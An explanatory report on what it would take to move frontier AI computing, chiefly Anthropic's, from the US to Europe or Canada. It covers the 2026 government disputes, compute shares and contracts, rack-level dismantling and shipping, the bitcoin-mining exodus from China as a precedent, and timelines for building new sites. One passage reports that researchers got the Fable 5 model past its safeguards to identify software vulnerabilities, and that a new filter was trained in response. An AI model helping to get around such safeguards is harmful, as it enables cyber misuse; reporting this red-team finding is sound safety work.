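# Moving frontier AI computing from the United States to Europe or Canada: logistics, cost and delay

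## What moving abroad would mean, and where the compute is now

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, train the most capable AI models. They need compute, the computing power for training and running models, which comes from specialised chips in very large data centres. About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States in 2025. A developer that chose to leave the country, or had to, would need to find or build replacement compute elsewhere. Most proposals name Europe, sometimes together with Canada. How long this would take and how far the developer would fall behind its rivals in the meantime became practical questions in 2026, after the US government twice acted against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models.

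### The disputes of 2026

Anthropic's first dispute was with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The company had worked with the US military since June 2024 and wanted two exceptions to the lawful use of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans at home and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose without limits from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). On 26 February 2026, TechInformed reports, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said the department had threatened to drop the company and label it a "supply chain risk" if it kept the exceptions. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the label. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments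 from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American firm and that the company would go to court.

The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted it as covering a customer's use of Claude only when that use was a direct part of a contract with the department, and not in the customer's other business. A federal judge, Rita Lin, later temporarily blocked the designation, while a second case was pending in the appeals court in Washington. HackerNoon's *London Is Coming for Anthropic*, an openly partisan account, quotes her ruling. On 2 June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) still described the dispute as unresolved.

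The second intervention came ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released one model in two versions: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber-defence partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both versions, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

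In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter against the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce in which Anthropic promised federal evaluators early access to new models, while investors in its planned stock-market listing still faced the risk of the government turning off a model again.

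The February measures concerned sales to the government, and the June order concerned who could use two particular models. Neither applied to chips or buildings. Hosting Fable 5 in Frankfurt or Montreal would not have kept it available to European customers in June, because Anthropic, as an American company, would still have had to obey the order. This limits what moving the computing alone could achieve.

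Foreign governments nonetheless saw the episode as a reason to act. European officials had long worried about an American "kill switch" for AI, and Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected reactions from politicians who thought the shutdown was an example of one. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission that member states should explore "the strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic in the EU. His letter, which insider.gr's *Αυστρία* describes from a Bloomberg report, offered legal certainty, market access, capital and a fitting framework of values, but gave no detail on how the company would operate there. Knudsen (2026), in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, doubted that the invitation was realistic. Britain had already made more modest plans. After the quarrel with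 the Pentagon, its officials prepared proposals for a larger London office and a stock listing in both countries, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul britanic încearcă să atragă startup-ul AI Anthropic*, which relays the Financial Times.

Whether companies can feasibly leave also matters to arguments over regulation. A company that says new rules will drive it abroad has a stronger bargaining position if it could move within a year than if moving would make it lose the race with its competitors.

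### What the machines do

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and their power supply and cooling. In a training data centre, the computers contain AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, and fast links let many thousands of these chips work on a single model. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Researchers also use the chips for experiments, such as smaller training runs and tests of new methods. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users.

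The industry measures these sites by electrical power, since the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). That is about two kilowatts per chip, roughly the draw of an electric kettle. At the same ratio, a one-gigawatt campus would run somewhat under half a million chips.

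The best recent figures on how a developer divides its compute come from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which the company made public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that at most 27 percent of this went on serving paying customers, down from 44 percent a year earlier, and at least $5.93 billion, or about 66 percent, went on training, research and internal use. Free access for users accounts for the small remainder. By contrast, inference took half of OpenAI's compute in mid-2025, according to Grimm's *Building liberal compute*, though that figure measures computing power rather than spending and is a year older.

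The division matters for a move because serving is much easier to spread around the world than training. Any site with a copy of the weights and enough chips can answer a user's request, while a large training run works best on one big cluster, or on a few with very good connections. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool for all these uses and says that customer demand has consistently exceeded it. A company in that position has no idle reserve, so if it lost part of its fleet it would have to turn customers away, slow its research, or both.

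### Four kinds of move

Most talk of "moving" an AI company runs together several different operations, and they do different things to the machines.

A developer can change its legal seat by setting up a parent company in London or Paris, perhaps with a local stock listing, and leaving its chips where they are. The British proposals were a mild version of this. Changing the legal seat requires no construction, but all of the developer's US chips stay within reach of US law. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Anton Leicht expects that Washington would use that legal power. He says it could restrict a foreign firm's remote use of American chips and curtail the access of any US subsidiary the firm left behind.

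It can instead keep its American sites and put only new capacity abroad, so that the foreign share grows each year. Anthropic has taken first steps towards this. In April 2026 it advertised for data-centre contract specialists in London and Sydney, its first such team outside the United States, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US*. The London post covers Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, as well as newer markets in northern and southern Europe. *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by October the company was hiring infrastructure veterans from Google as its data-centre plans grew in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Job advertisements are weak evidence that gigawatts of capacity will follow, though, and by April OpenAI had put its Stargate projects in Britain and Norway on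 hold.

Renting capacity that already exists abroad would avoid the wait for construction. Anthropic has rented on a large scale inside the United States, where by May 2026 it had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for space in the Colossus clusters of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, sees the deal as a sign of scarcity, since Anthropic had to buy from a direct competitor. A developer trying to do the same in Europe would find very few landlords with a comparable cluster.

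The last possibility is to unplug installed chips and ship them. Only their owner can decide to do that, and the owner is often a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that rents out computing power from its data centres.

The length of the delay depends mainly on whether the American sites keep running while foreign ones are built. In a planned move they do, so the developer's total compute never falls. It is set back only to the extent that the foreign sites open later or cost more than the American sites it would otherwise have built. In a forced exit, the developer loses most or all of its US computing at once and must rely on whatever it can rent elsewhere until new sites open. A planned move can also turn into a forced exit. If Leicht is right about Washington's likely response, a company that began by changing its legal seat and meant to keep its American sites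 might lose them.

### Where the compute stands

Estimates of each country's share of AI computing agree fairly well. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of high-performance AI compute at around 75 percent in 2025 and the EU's at under 5 percent. Grimm gives 74 percent for the United States, 14 percent for China and 6 percent for Europe. Nolan cites the research firm Epoch AI for a combined American and Chinese share of roughly 90 percent, close to Grimm's total of 88 percent for the two countries. Some of this agreement may come from shared data, as the Carnegie report also draws on Epoch.

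A figure for Canada is harder to find. Grimm's figures leave about 6 percent for all countries outside the United States, China and Europe combined. Canada's share must be smaller than that, because the 6 percent also includes the Gulf states, Japan, India and every other remaining country.

Even the Carnegie report, from June 2026, relies on shares from 2025. Europe has probably not caught up since then. Grimm notes that most new compute is being built outside Europe, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the gigawatt-scale projects in France and Australia to match, at best, what industry leaders built years earlier.

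Europe's share of the world's computing power can overstate what it offers a company that needs one very large site. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one American campus, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Leicht similarly compares EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, which has about 57,000 AI accelerators, with the million or so Trainium2 chips that Amazon was bringing online for Anthropic. The ratio is about one to eighteen, but it leaves out Europe's private data centres and treats different chips as equivalent.

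Oisín Cahalane, who favours inviting Anthropic to Europe, puts the continent's data-centre capacity at about 15 gigawatts, against 50 in the United States, a ratio of nearly one to three. His figures cover all data centres. The gap in AI computing is far wider, at one to twelve or more on the shares above, which suggests that much of Europe's capacity does other work. The grid connections at those sites have some value, but the sites do not offer a stock of available AI chips.

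### Who owns it

Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to the Carnegie estimate. That is at least five times what the whole EU hosts, though the Google figure counts computing power by owner and the EU figure counts it by location. Google designs its own chips and can choose where to install the next ones. Meta also builds for itself. Shamir puts Meta's 2026 capital spending at $125 billion, and its Hyperion campus is to start at 2 gigawatts and grow to 5. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now lists the Colossus clusters in its accounts and rents capacity in them to Anthropic. OpenAI's Abilene site is also in the United States.

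Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer that rents compute. Until 2026 it worked only with cloud providers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it. Anthropic uses Trainium chips, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, so it does not depend on one manufacturer, but American companies design all four kinds of chip.

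Several filings disclose the main contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes minimum payments from an amended prospectus. The investment site InterCapital gives capacities, and Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* uses the suppliers' disclosures.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW of Trainium capacity under a ten-year deal of April 2026; minimum payments of $110.0 billion | InterCapital; Sean |
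| Google, with the chip designer Broadcom | About 3.5 GW of TPU capacity from 2027 through 2031; minimum payments to Google of $121.3 billion | InterCapital; Sean |
| Microsoft | Minimum payments of $44.9 billion | Sean |
| SpaceX | Capacity in two clusters at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029; either side can cancel on 90 days' notice | Cape Fear Advisors |
| TeraWulf | About 401 MW in Kentucky on a twenty-year lease, for delivery in 2027 and 2028 | Cape Fear Advisors |

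Much of this capacity does not exist yet. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power, permits and running machines. Anthropic's prospectus gives no figure in gigawatts for the company's current use.

Anthropic may soon use chips owned by neither a cloud provider nor Anthropic itself. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Those chips would reportedly be in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans data centres of its own. It has earmarked $50 billion for sites in the United States. If Anthropic owned both the buildings and the chips, it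 could decide for itself what to ship, but it is still a long way from owning both.

Anthropic's contracts also tie it to America financially. It owes the three cloud providers at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential prospectus, reported a larger total of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. MarketWatch arrived at up to $807 billion by adding potential spending. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the two as the same measure. The $276.2 billion figure is the most useful here because it is a minimum. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, worries about what such commitments would do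 to the company's margins if customers left. Choosing to leave the United States would create the same problem, because Anthropic would be paying for American capacity and its foreign replacement at once.

The SpaceX contract is the exception. Anthropic could leave it within three months, but SpaceX could also end it that quickly without any government involvement.

### The case for and against leaving

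Leicht wrote his essay the week after Hegseth's announcement, when Europeans on social media were already discussing a rescue. He thinks they mistook a frontier developer for an ordinary software firm, a group of engineers who might be persuaded to move to Paris. He sees such a company as a fairly thin layer on top of its compute, especially the gigawatt-scale clusters due within a year or two. He argues that to keep Anthropic competitive, a host would have to supply similar clusters on a similar schedule, and that no group of democracies could do so. He adds that the company would probably lose its American compute if it left visibly, and that a long pause would be especially unattractive to it because it believes the next few years of AI progress will be decisive.

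Leicht's other argument is about capital. Anthropic wanted to be the first large AI company on the stock market, and a move would mean starting again with investors on a smaller exchange while OpenAI listed first. This argument is now dated. By late October Anthropic was aiming for a Nasdaq listing in the week of 16 November, and OpenAI had postponed its own until the following year. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion. Once the shares trade, the race to list first will no longer be a reason to stay. The compute argument has become stronger, since the contracts above have grown larger than anything Leicht mentioned.

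Leicht also opposes making a public offer that Anthropic would be sure to refuse. He argues that the US administration knows Anthropic cannot leave, so an invitation would not give the company the leverage some Europeans expected, and Anthropic would have to reject it loudly to avoid further punishment. Austria still made its public approach in June. At the end of that month, Anthropic promised the US government closer cooperation. This fits Leicht's account, but the company had strong reasons to make that promise even without Austria's letter.

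Leicht instead proposes that allied countries host a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business. A country hosting part of a developer's fleet could enforce a contract for access to the models, because it could shut the local data centre if the developer broke the contract. It would also gain some influence over world supply and some tax revenue from AI. To attract developers, governments would sign long contracts for AI in public administration, bring in pension and sovereign wealth funds as investors, allow training on terms as liberal as America's, and let developers build their own power plants. Leicht wants governments to do this in close contact with Washington, as an investment in American firms, because he expects retaliation against anything that resembles poaching.

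Grimm, writing from a European perspective, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks Anthropic is very unlikely to move, because it would leave behind all its infrastructure, which the US government might seize, and because the move would be politically untenable for both the company and European governments. But he thinks Europe should compete hard for American developers' new data centres, especially those for inference. He argues that the EU's planned, publicly supported "AI gigafactories" lack a customer, since firms such as Siemens and SAP do not need that much compute, while American developers do. He concedes that European data and copyright law make training difficult, but he expects demand for inference to grow anyway. He also expects applications such as voice to favour data centres close to users.

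Cahalane makes the fuller case for inviting the whole company. He argues that Europe would gain a frontier developer, which it lacks, and some independence in a technology he compares to defence. Anthropic would gain political stability and regulators closer to its own views on safety. Pröll's letter adds that a company of this size would attract talent and keep capital in Europe without harming local firms. Yet Cahalane's account of the obstacles is close to Leicht's. He thinks Anthropic would need two gigawatts immediately, and he notes that Washington could cut a European Anthropic off from Nvidia's chips and the American clouds. He differs from the sceptics mostly in placing more value on trying. He sees the shortage of infrastructure as a reason for Europe to hurry rather than, as they do, a reason for the company to stay.

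The more modest plan of hosting American compute has a weakness too. Shamir, like Grimm and Leicht, hopes it would give Washington more to lose by cutting Europe off. A reader of Shamir's essay objected that the June order worked through the company's duty to obey the US executive, which applies wherever its servers are. The objection is sound, though hosting does give a European government some leverage. It can switch off a data centre on its territory, or threaten to, but it cannot make an American company run a model there against an American order. Grimm imagines that a developer might one day resist its own government and use European sites as an escape valve, but he calls this unlikely, and the sites would have to exist first.

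## Moving installed chips and buying new ones

A developer could fill a data centre abroad with chips from its American sites or with new ones from the factory. Either way, it would need a hall with enough power and cooling. The machines could cross the Atlantic in weeks, but most of the delay comes from preparing the hall.

### What one rack needs

The natural unit for a move is the rack, a steel cabinet taller than a person. OpenAI's Abilene site uses Nvidia's GB200 racks. Nvidia's guide *Hardware* lists 18 compute trays per rack, with four GPUs each, and nine switch trays that connect the 72 GPUs. Copper wiring at the back of the rack carries data between the GPUs so quickly that software can treat them almost as one very large chip.

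Such a rack weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. It draws 132 kilowatts, and the server maker HPE specifies liquid cooling for 115 of these and air cooling for the other 17. HPE lists the similar but newer GB300 rack at about 1.5 tonnes with coolant and 2.5 metres tall. It draws 132 kilowatts in normal use and about 155 at peak, and HPE advises data centres to provide wiring for 192. The rack covers less than two-thirds of a square metre, so the floor must bear more than two tonnes per square metre.

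Cooling is the hardest of these needs to meet in an ordinary building. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and then through a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to the building's water. One of HPE's heat exchangers serves at most eight racks. Lenovo, which sells the same Nvidia design, requires 59 litres of coolant a minute for each rack if the coolant arrives at 25 °C, and 177 litres if it arrives at 45 °C. Cooling is therefore somewhat easier in cold places such as Canada and northern Europe.

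A partial workaround for halls without a water supply is to use units that transfer heat from the coolant to the air. Supermicro (2025) offers these with capacities of 180 or 240 kilowatts. One unit could handle the liquid-cooled part of one or two racks. A cluster like Abilene's would need at least 700, and the building would still have to remove the hot air.

### Taking a cluster apart and rebuilding it

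Before physically moving installed chips, the operator stops the jobs, saves the state of any training run and copies the stored data to another site. The operator can send model weights and code over the network.

Next, technicians drain the coolant, because a lorry in winter could easily get too cold for a rack with liquid inside. Lenovo requires a switched-off rack to stay above 5 °C if it contains water and above 10 °C if it contains a glycol mixture, but permits temperatures down to −40 °C if it is filled with nitrogen. In Lenovo's *Remove compute tray* instructions, a technician opens a drain valve, blows compressed air through the tray for about five minutes and then fills it with nitrogen. A rack has 27 liquid-cooled trays, so the compressed air alone would take about two and a quarter hours if one crew drained them in turn.

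The slightly pressurized nitrogen keeps moisture and dust out of the trays during transport. For its newer liquid-cooled switches, Nvidia tells installers to check this pressure before inserting them. If it is too low, they must refill the switch to a higher pressure and wait 12 hours to see whether it leaks. Lenovo's *Installation Guidelines* call for pumps, gas cylinders, lifting equipment and spill kits, and reserve the work for certified technicians or people who accept responsibility for the risks. Nvidia (2025) asks owners to contact its support staff for help moving a GB200 system.

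The data center industry seems to have more practice installing new racks than moving used ones. The Open Compute Project's *Liquid Cooling Logistics and Integration White Paper*, an industry guide, has less than a page on decommissioning and preparing equipment for reuse.

Crews also have to disconnect each rack from the network. Supermicro lists four network adapters in each compute tray, which makes 72 links per rack in addition to the copper wiring inside it. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 100,000 such links, plus the cables between switches. The fibre has to fit a different floor plan at the new site, so crews could probably not reuse all of it.

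The developer could ship whole racks or remove the trays and ship them separately. Whole racks keep their internal wiring intact, but they are heavy and tall. Trays are easier to handle. Lenovo lists a compute tray at 29 kilograms and a switch tray at 17, and all the trays in a rack together weigh about 675 kilograms, roughly half the rack's total weight. If it shipped only the trays, the developer would need empty racks, power shelves and coolant pipes at the destination, and crews would have to reassemble everything there.

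Customs should cause only a minor delay if the owner's papers are in order. Computers generally enter the EU, Britain and Canada duty-free under a World Trade Organization agreement, and businesses can normally reclaim the value-added tax on imports. Export licensing, however, could stop a shipment altogether.

When the racks arrive, crews anchor them, connect the power and refill the cooling loops. RDP's *Commissioning a Liquid-Cooled AI Rack*, a hardware vendor's guide, estimates that the cooling work takes one to three days per rack. The crew flushes the loop, tests it for leaks under pressure, fills it, removes trapped air and checks the coolant's chemistry before anyone switches on the GPUs. Nvidia's recommended stress test takes about 20 minutes per system. Testing the whole cluster takes much longer, because one bad cable among thousands can slow or stop a large training job.

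Some parts will fail. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to at least 2 percent of those in use, even for a cluster that isn't moved. For a cluster the size of Abilene, that would be about 500 compute trays. It is uncertain how many more parts would fail after a journey.

### The example of Abilene

The Carnegie estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues of 100,000 GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts is ambiguous, because "GB200" can mean either a single GPU or a module with two GPUs and one ordinary processor. Single GPUs fit the power figure better. They would fill about 1,390 racks drawing 183 megawatts, while the same number of modules would fill 2,780 racks drawing 367 megawatts. Nvidia also allows 1.2 megawatts for a standard block, which in this design has eight GB200 racks. At that rate, 1,390 racks need about 208 megawatts, which is close to the estimate.

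These racks weigh about 1,900 tonnes. A complete cluster also contains racks for networking, storage and management. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* configuration has ten of these for every sixteen compute racks, so a cluster the size of Abilene would have around 870 of them. If they weigh a tonne each and packing adds a quarter to the total weight, the shipment comes to about 3,500 tonnes.

A large cargo aircraft carries roughly 100 tonnes, so the shipment would take 20 to 35 flights. The lower number covers only the bare compute racks. Without packaging, the trays alone would weigh about 940 tonnes and fit on around ten flights. Getting everything to the airport would take 100 to 175 lorry loads of 20 tonnes each. If the destination were in Canada, the lorries could drive the whole way.

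The time depends mostly on how many trained crews the developer can find. The table assumes 50 crews working in parallel at each end, which may be optimistic given the certification that Lenovo requires.

| Stage | Time for about 1,390 racks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down, drain, disconnect and pack | About 4 weeks | One rack per crew per day |
| Air freight | 3 to 5 weeks, mostly overlapping with the draining | One flight of 100 tonnes a day |
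| Customs | A few days per shipment | Complete paperwork, no licensing dispute |
| Install, refill and check for leaks | 4 to 12 weeks, partly overlapping with the freight | One to three days per rack, from RDP |
| Reconnect the network, test the cluster, replace failed parts | 2 to 6 weeks | Rough assumption |

With these overlaps, the move would take about two to five months from the first shutdown to the return of the full cluster. For comparison, the Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and had an estimated 100,000 running by December. Those six months included waiting for new buildings and deliveries, so installation in a finished hall might be faster. Nvidia (2023) advertised that a standard cluster of its older H100 chips "deploys in weeks", but that was a sales claim for a much simpler system.

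All these times assume that a suitable hall is ready. For 1,390 racks, the hall would need 200 megawatts of electricity, about 174 of HPE's heat exchangers and a coolant flow of at least 82,000 litres a minute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting from project approval to the first running chips takes 24 months in the United States and two to three years in most other countries they studied. By comparison, sending every flight on the same day would save the developer at most a month.

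### Old chips or new ones

Moving a working cluster also means losing its output while it is switched off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with chips of this generation brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or nearly $400 million for a site of Abilene's size. A complete shutdown of two to five months would cost about $0.8 billion to $2 billion in lost sales. The developer could move the cluster in stages so that part of it keeps earning revenue, but a large training run would still lose the cluster it depends on.

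Age is another problem. Suppose an AI chip is useful for about four years. The chips at Abilene arrived in the second half of 2025. If a developer approved a European hall in late 2026 and it opened two years later, the chips would be about three years old and have roughly one useful year left. If they stayed useful for six years, as they might for less demanding work, they would have about three years left, which would strengthen the case for shipping them. In a forced exit, the chips might have to sit in storage until the hall opened, which would use up half of a four-year life.

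New chips would also make better use of the hall. According to Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, a GB300 rack provides 1.5 times the AI performance of a GB200 rack, and HPE lists the same normal power draw for both. The performance comparison uses the very low numerical precision common in inference, so the gain for training may be different. If the developer is short of powered space abroad, filling it with GB200 racks would give up as much as a third of the computing it could hold. By 2028, the alternative to the old racks would be still newer designs.

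Shipping old chips makes sense mainly when a finished data hall is available abroad but new chips are not. This might be the case for a developer that had lost its US sites but could still get its hardware out. A developer making a planned move would do better to leave the old chips running in the United States and put new ones in the foreign hall.

Some chips are also hard to separate from their buildings. The Brookings Institution's *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that standalone GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while some other AI chips are much harder to take, and it calls training clusters "costly and slow to reconstitute". The paper focuses on theft and dependence on host countries, but the same physical differences affect a lawful move. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips sit in racks and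 networks designed for those companies' own data centres. Even if Anthropic could buy the chips it uses there, it would need a compatible data hall and continued technical support from the maker. Racks that several server makers sell, such as Nvidia's, can go to more sites.

### What happened when bitcoin miners left China

The nearest precedent for a sudden move of computing on this scale is the departure of bitcoin miners from China in 2021. Miners earn new coins by running specialised computers that compete to add transactions to bitcoin's public ledger. China's share of the hashrate, the combined speed of all these machines, reached about 75 percent in September 2019 but had already shrunk considerably by the time the government banned mining in June 2021.

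The worldwide hashrate fell by 38 percent that month, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). This was roughly China's share before the ban, which suggests that Chinese miners all switched off at about the same time. The rate was lowest on 27 June, at 57 exahashes (quintillion guesses) per second, then recovered by 20 percent over July and August. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reports that it reached 194 exahashes per second by 21 December, almost its level before the ban. The recovery had taken about six months, and the rate set a new record in February 2022.

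Many of the machines seem to have gone where power and space were available. The American share of mining rose from 16.8 percent at the end of April 2021 to 35.4 percent in August. Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2 to 18.1 percent and Russia's from 6.8 to about 11 percent. But Kazakhstan then suffered repeated power cuts and a week without internet, and its share fell to 13.2 percent by January 2022. Its government raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered operations. Canada's mining grew only slightly between August and January, so its share of the growing total fell from 9.6 to 6.5 percent.

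The network's six-month recovery probably makes the machines' move look faster than it was. Reported mining in China went from almost nothing in August to 30 exahashes per second in September, or 22 percent of the world total. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it unlikely that anyone could build so much hidden capacity in a month, and more likely that many miners had never stopped and had used foreign proxy servers to hide where they were. Newly made machines may also have added to the recovery elsewhere. The figures show how quickly the network regained its speed, but not how long a typical Chinese machine was out of use.

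Even so, moving was easier for miners than it would be for an AI developer. Miners were used to it. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* shows mining shifting to Sichuan each rainy season. A mining machine works on its own, is usually cooled by fans, and needs little more than electricity and a basic internet connection, so a miner can spread machines over many small sites and start each one as it arrives. An AI training cluster needs thousands of chips in one place, with liquid cooling and very fast links between them, and cannot do its main job until most of the chips work together. An AI company also has customers who expect an answer at any hour, whereas a miner that switches off loses only its own income.

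The bitcoin network also consists of many competing miners, so it could return to full speed even if some of the original firms never did. If Anthropic lost its computing, the AI industry might recover within months as customers moved to OpenAI or Google, but Anthropic itself would still have no chips. The bitcoin case is therefore best read as an optimistic comparison for an AI company forced to leave. The network needed half a year even though its machines were simple and hosts had room for them.

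### Getting new chips in 2026

A buyer could order much the same Nvidia rack for Frankfurt as for Texas. HPE sells power cables for both North American and international supplies, as well as a European version of the equipment that fills the cooling loops. Lenovo's power shelves accept three-phase supplies from 346 to 480 volts.

Getting a rack quickly is harder. *HPE NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 by Base Rack*, a listing by the British reseller 4Networks, gives a price of £1,455,613 before tax and shows the rack on backorder, with the lead time available on enquiry. HPE has a separate product code for compute trays, so the price probably doesn't cover a complete system. A listing for one rack is also weak evidence about an order for a thousand, which a developer or cloud provider would negotiate with the manufacturer.

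High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limit the supply of new AI chips, and both were scarce at the start of 2026. High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Each GPU in a GB300 rack has 288 gigabytes, according to Lenovo, so 100,000 GPUs need about 29 petabytes. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor in one unit, and most of it takes place at TSMC in Taiwan.

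These shortages affect buyers everywhere. In a planned move they would slow the developer's growth, but no more than if it had stayed in America. In a forced exit the developer would have to replace its lost chips from the same limited supply, in addition to buying the chips it had already planned to add. A company that had been using a million chips could have to wait behind several of its rivals' orders.

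Waiting for new chips need not delay a planned move. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A developer that ordered chips when it approved the building would have about two years before it needed them, so a one-year wait would not postpone the opening. The wait for chips would determine the opening date only if the developer found a hall that already had power and cooling.

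How suppliers allocate scarce chips depends on who makes them. Nvidia sells to cloud providers, server makers and developers, and a buyer with its own order could ask for delivery to a different country. Amazon and Google mostly install their chips in data centres they control, and they have promised Anthropic computing power. Anthropic would probably need the supplier to build or rent a site in Norway to have that capacity there instead of in Indiana. The planned TPU-leasing company could offer more freedom, though it would still depend on Google for the chips.

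If no government intervened, a buyer abroad could probably keep its place in the queue for chips as long as it could pay and its data hall was ready. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that computing equipment costs about the same worldwide, so a manufacturer would have little commercial reason to favor buyers in the United States. A bigger risk is that the hall won't be ready on time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect more operators to sign long contracts with chip designers, which could fix delivery dates years in advance. If the power then came late, the chips would sit in a warehouse. Assuming a four-year service life, each month of storage would waste about 2 percent of it.

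During a planned move, the developer could avoid this by sending the chips to one of its American sites. After a forced exit it would have no American site, so it would have to pay for idle chips or let another buyer take its delivery and order again later. It would also have less revenue to reassure suppliers, two of which, Amazon and Google, could use the chips themselves.

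## How long a new site takes to build and power

The opening date of a foreign site would depend mostly on how soon it could get electricity. Pankaj Sharma, an executive at the equipment maker Schneider Electric, estimated that a new data centre takes 18 months to build and new transmission lines take four to eight years (EnterpriseAM, citing the Economist). Developers try to avoid that wait by choosing land beside a strong part of the grid or by generating their own power. Much of the difference between fast and slow sites comes from how well they succeed.

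### From land to full load

The work starts with land and permits. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that companies usually seek permits for several sites at once while planning continues, and that outside firms often do this work and sell the viable sites to the big technology companies. A developer that buys such a site skips much of the early work. Local officials can still delay a project. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission postponed a decision on an Amazon data centre because of "unanswered questions", according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

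The developer also asks the utility for a grid connection of a certain size. Engineers study whether the nearby lines and substations can carry the extra load safely, and if they can't, the utility has to upgrade them first. In the United States this process generally takes one to three years, but up to seven in northern Virginia, according to International Energy Agency figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues reproduce. Speculative requests make the queue longer. Industry insiders report that about two-thirds of data centre power requests disappear when utilities ask developers to pay.

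A large site takes electricity from a high-voltage line, so it needs transformers to lower the voltage. Manufacturers make large transformers to order. North American buyers now wait more than two years on average, and sometimes five, compared with one year before the pandemic. A developer could order transformers before the utility has finished its study, but would risk paying for equipment it could not use.

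Construction can go ahead during these waits. At Abilene, the first building's shell was complete six months after land clearing began, according to Cleanview, an energy research firm that tracks data centres. Epoch AI assumes that installing the electrical equipment, cooling, racks and network takes 150 days from the completion of the roof, or longer if satellite images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing. Shell and interior together would take about 11 months if nothing ran late. A grid connection takes one to three years, so power usually arrives last.

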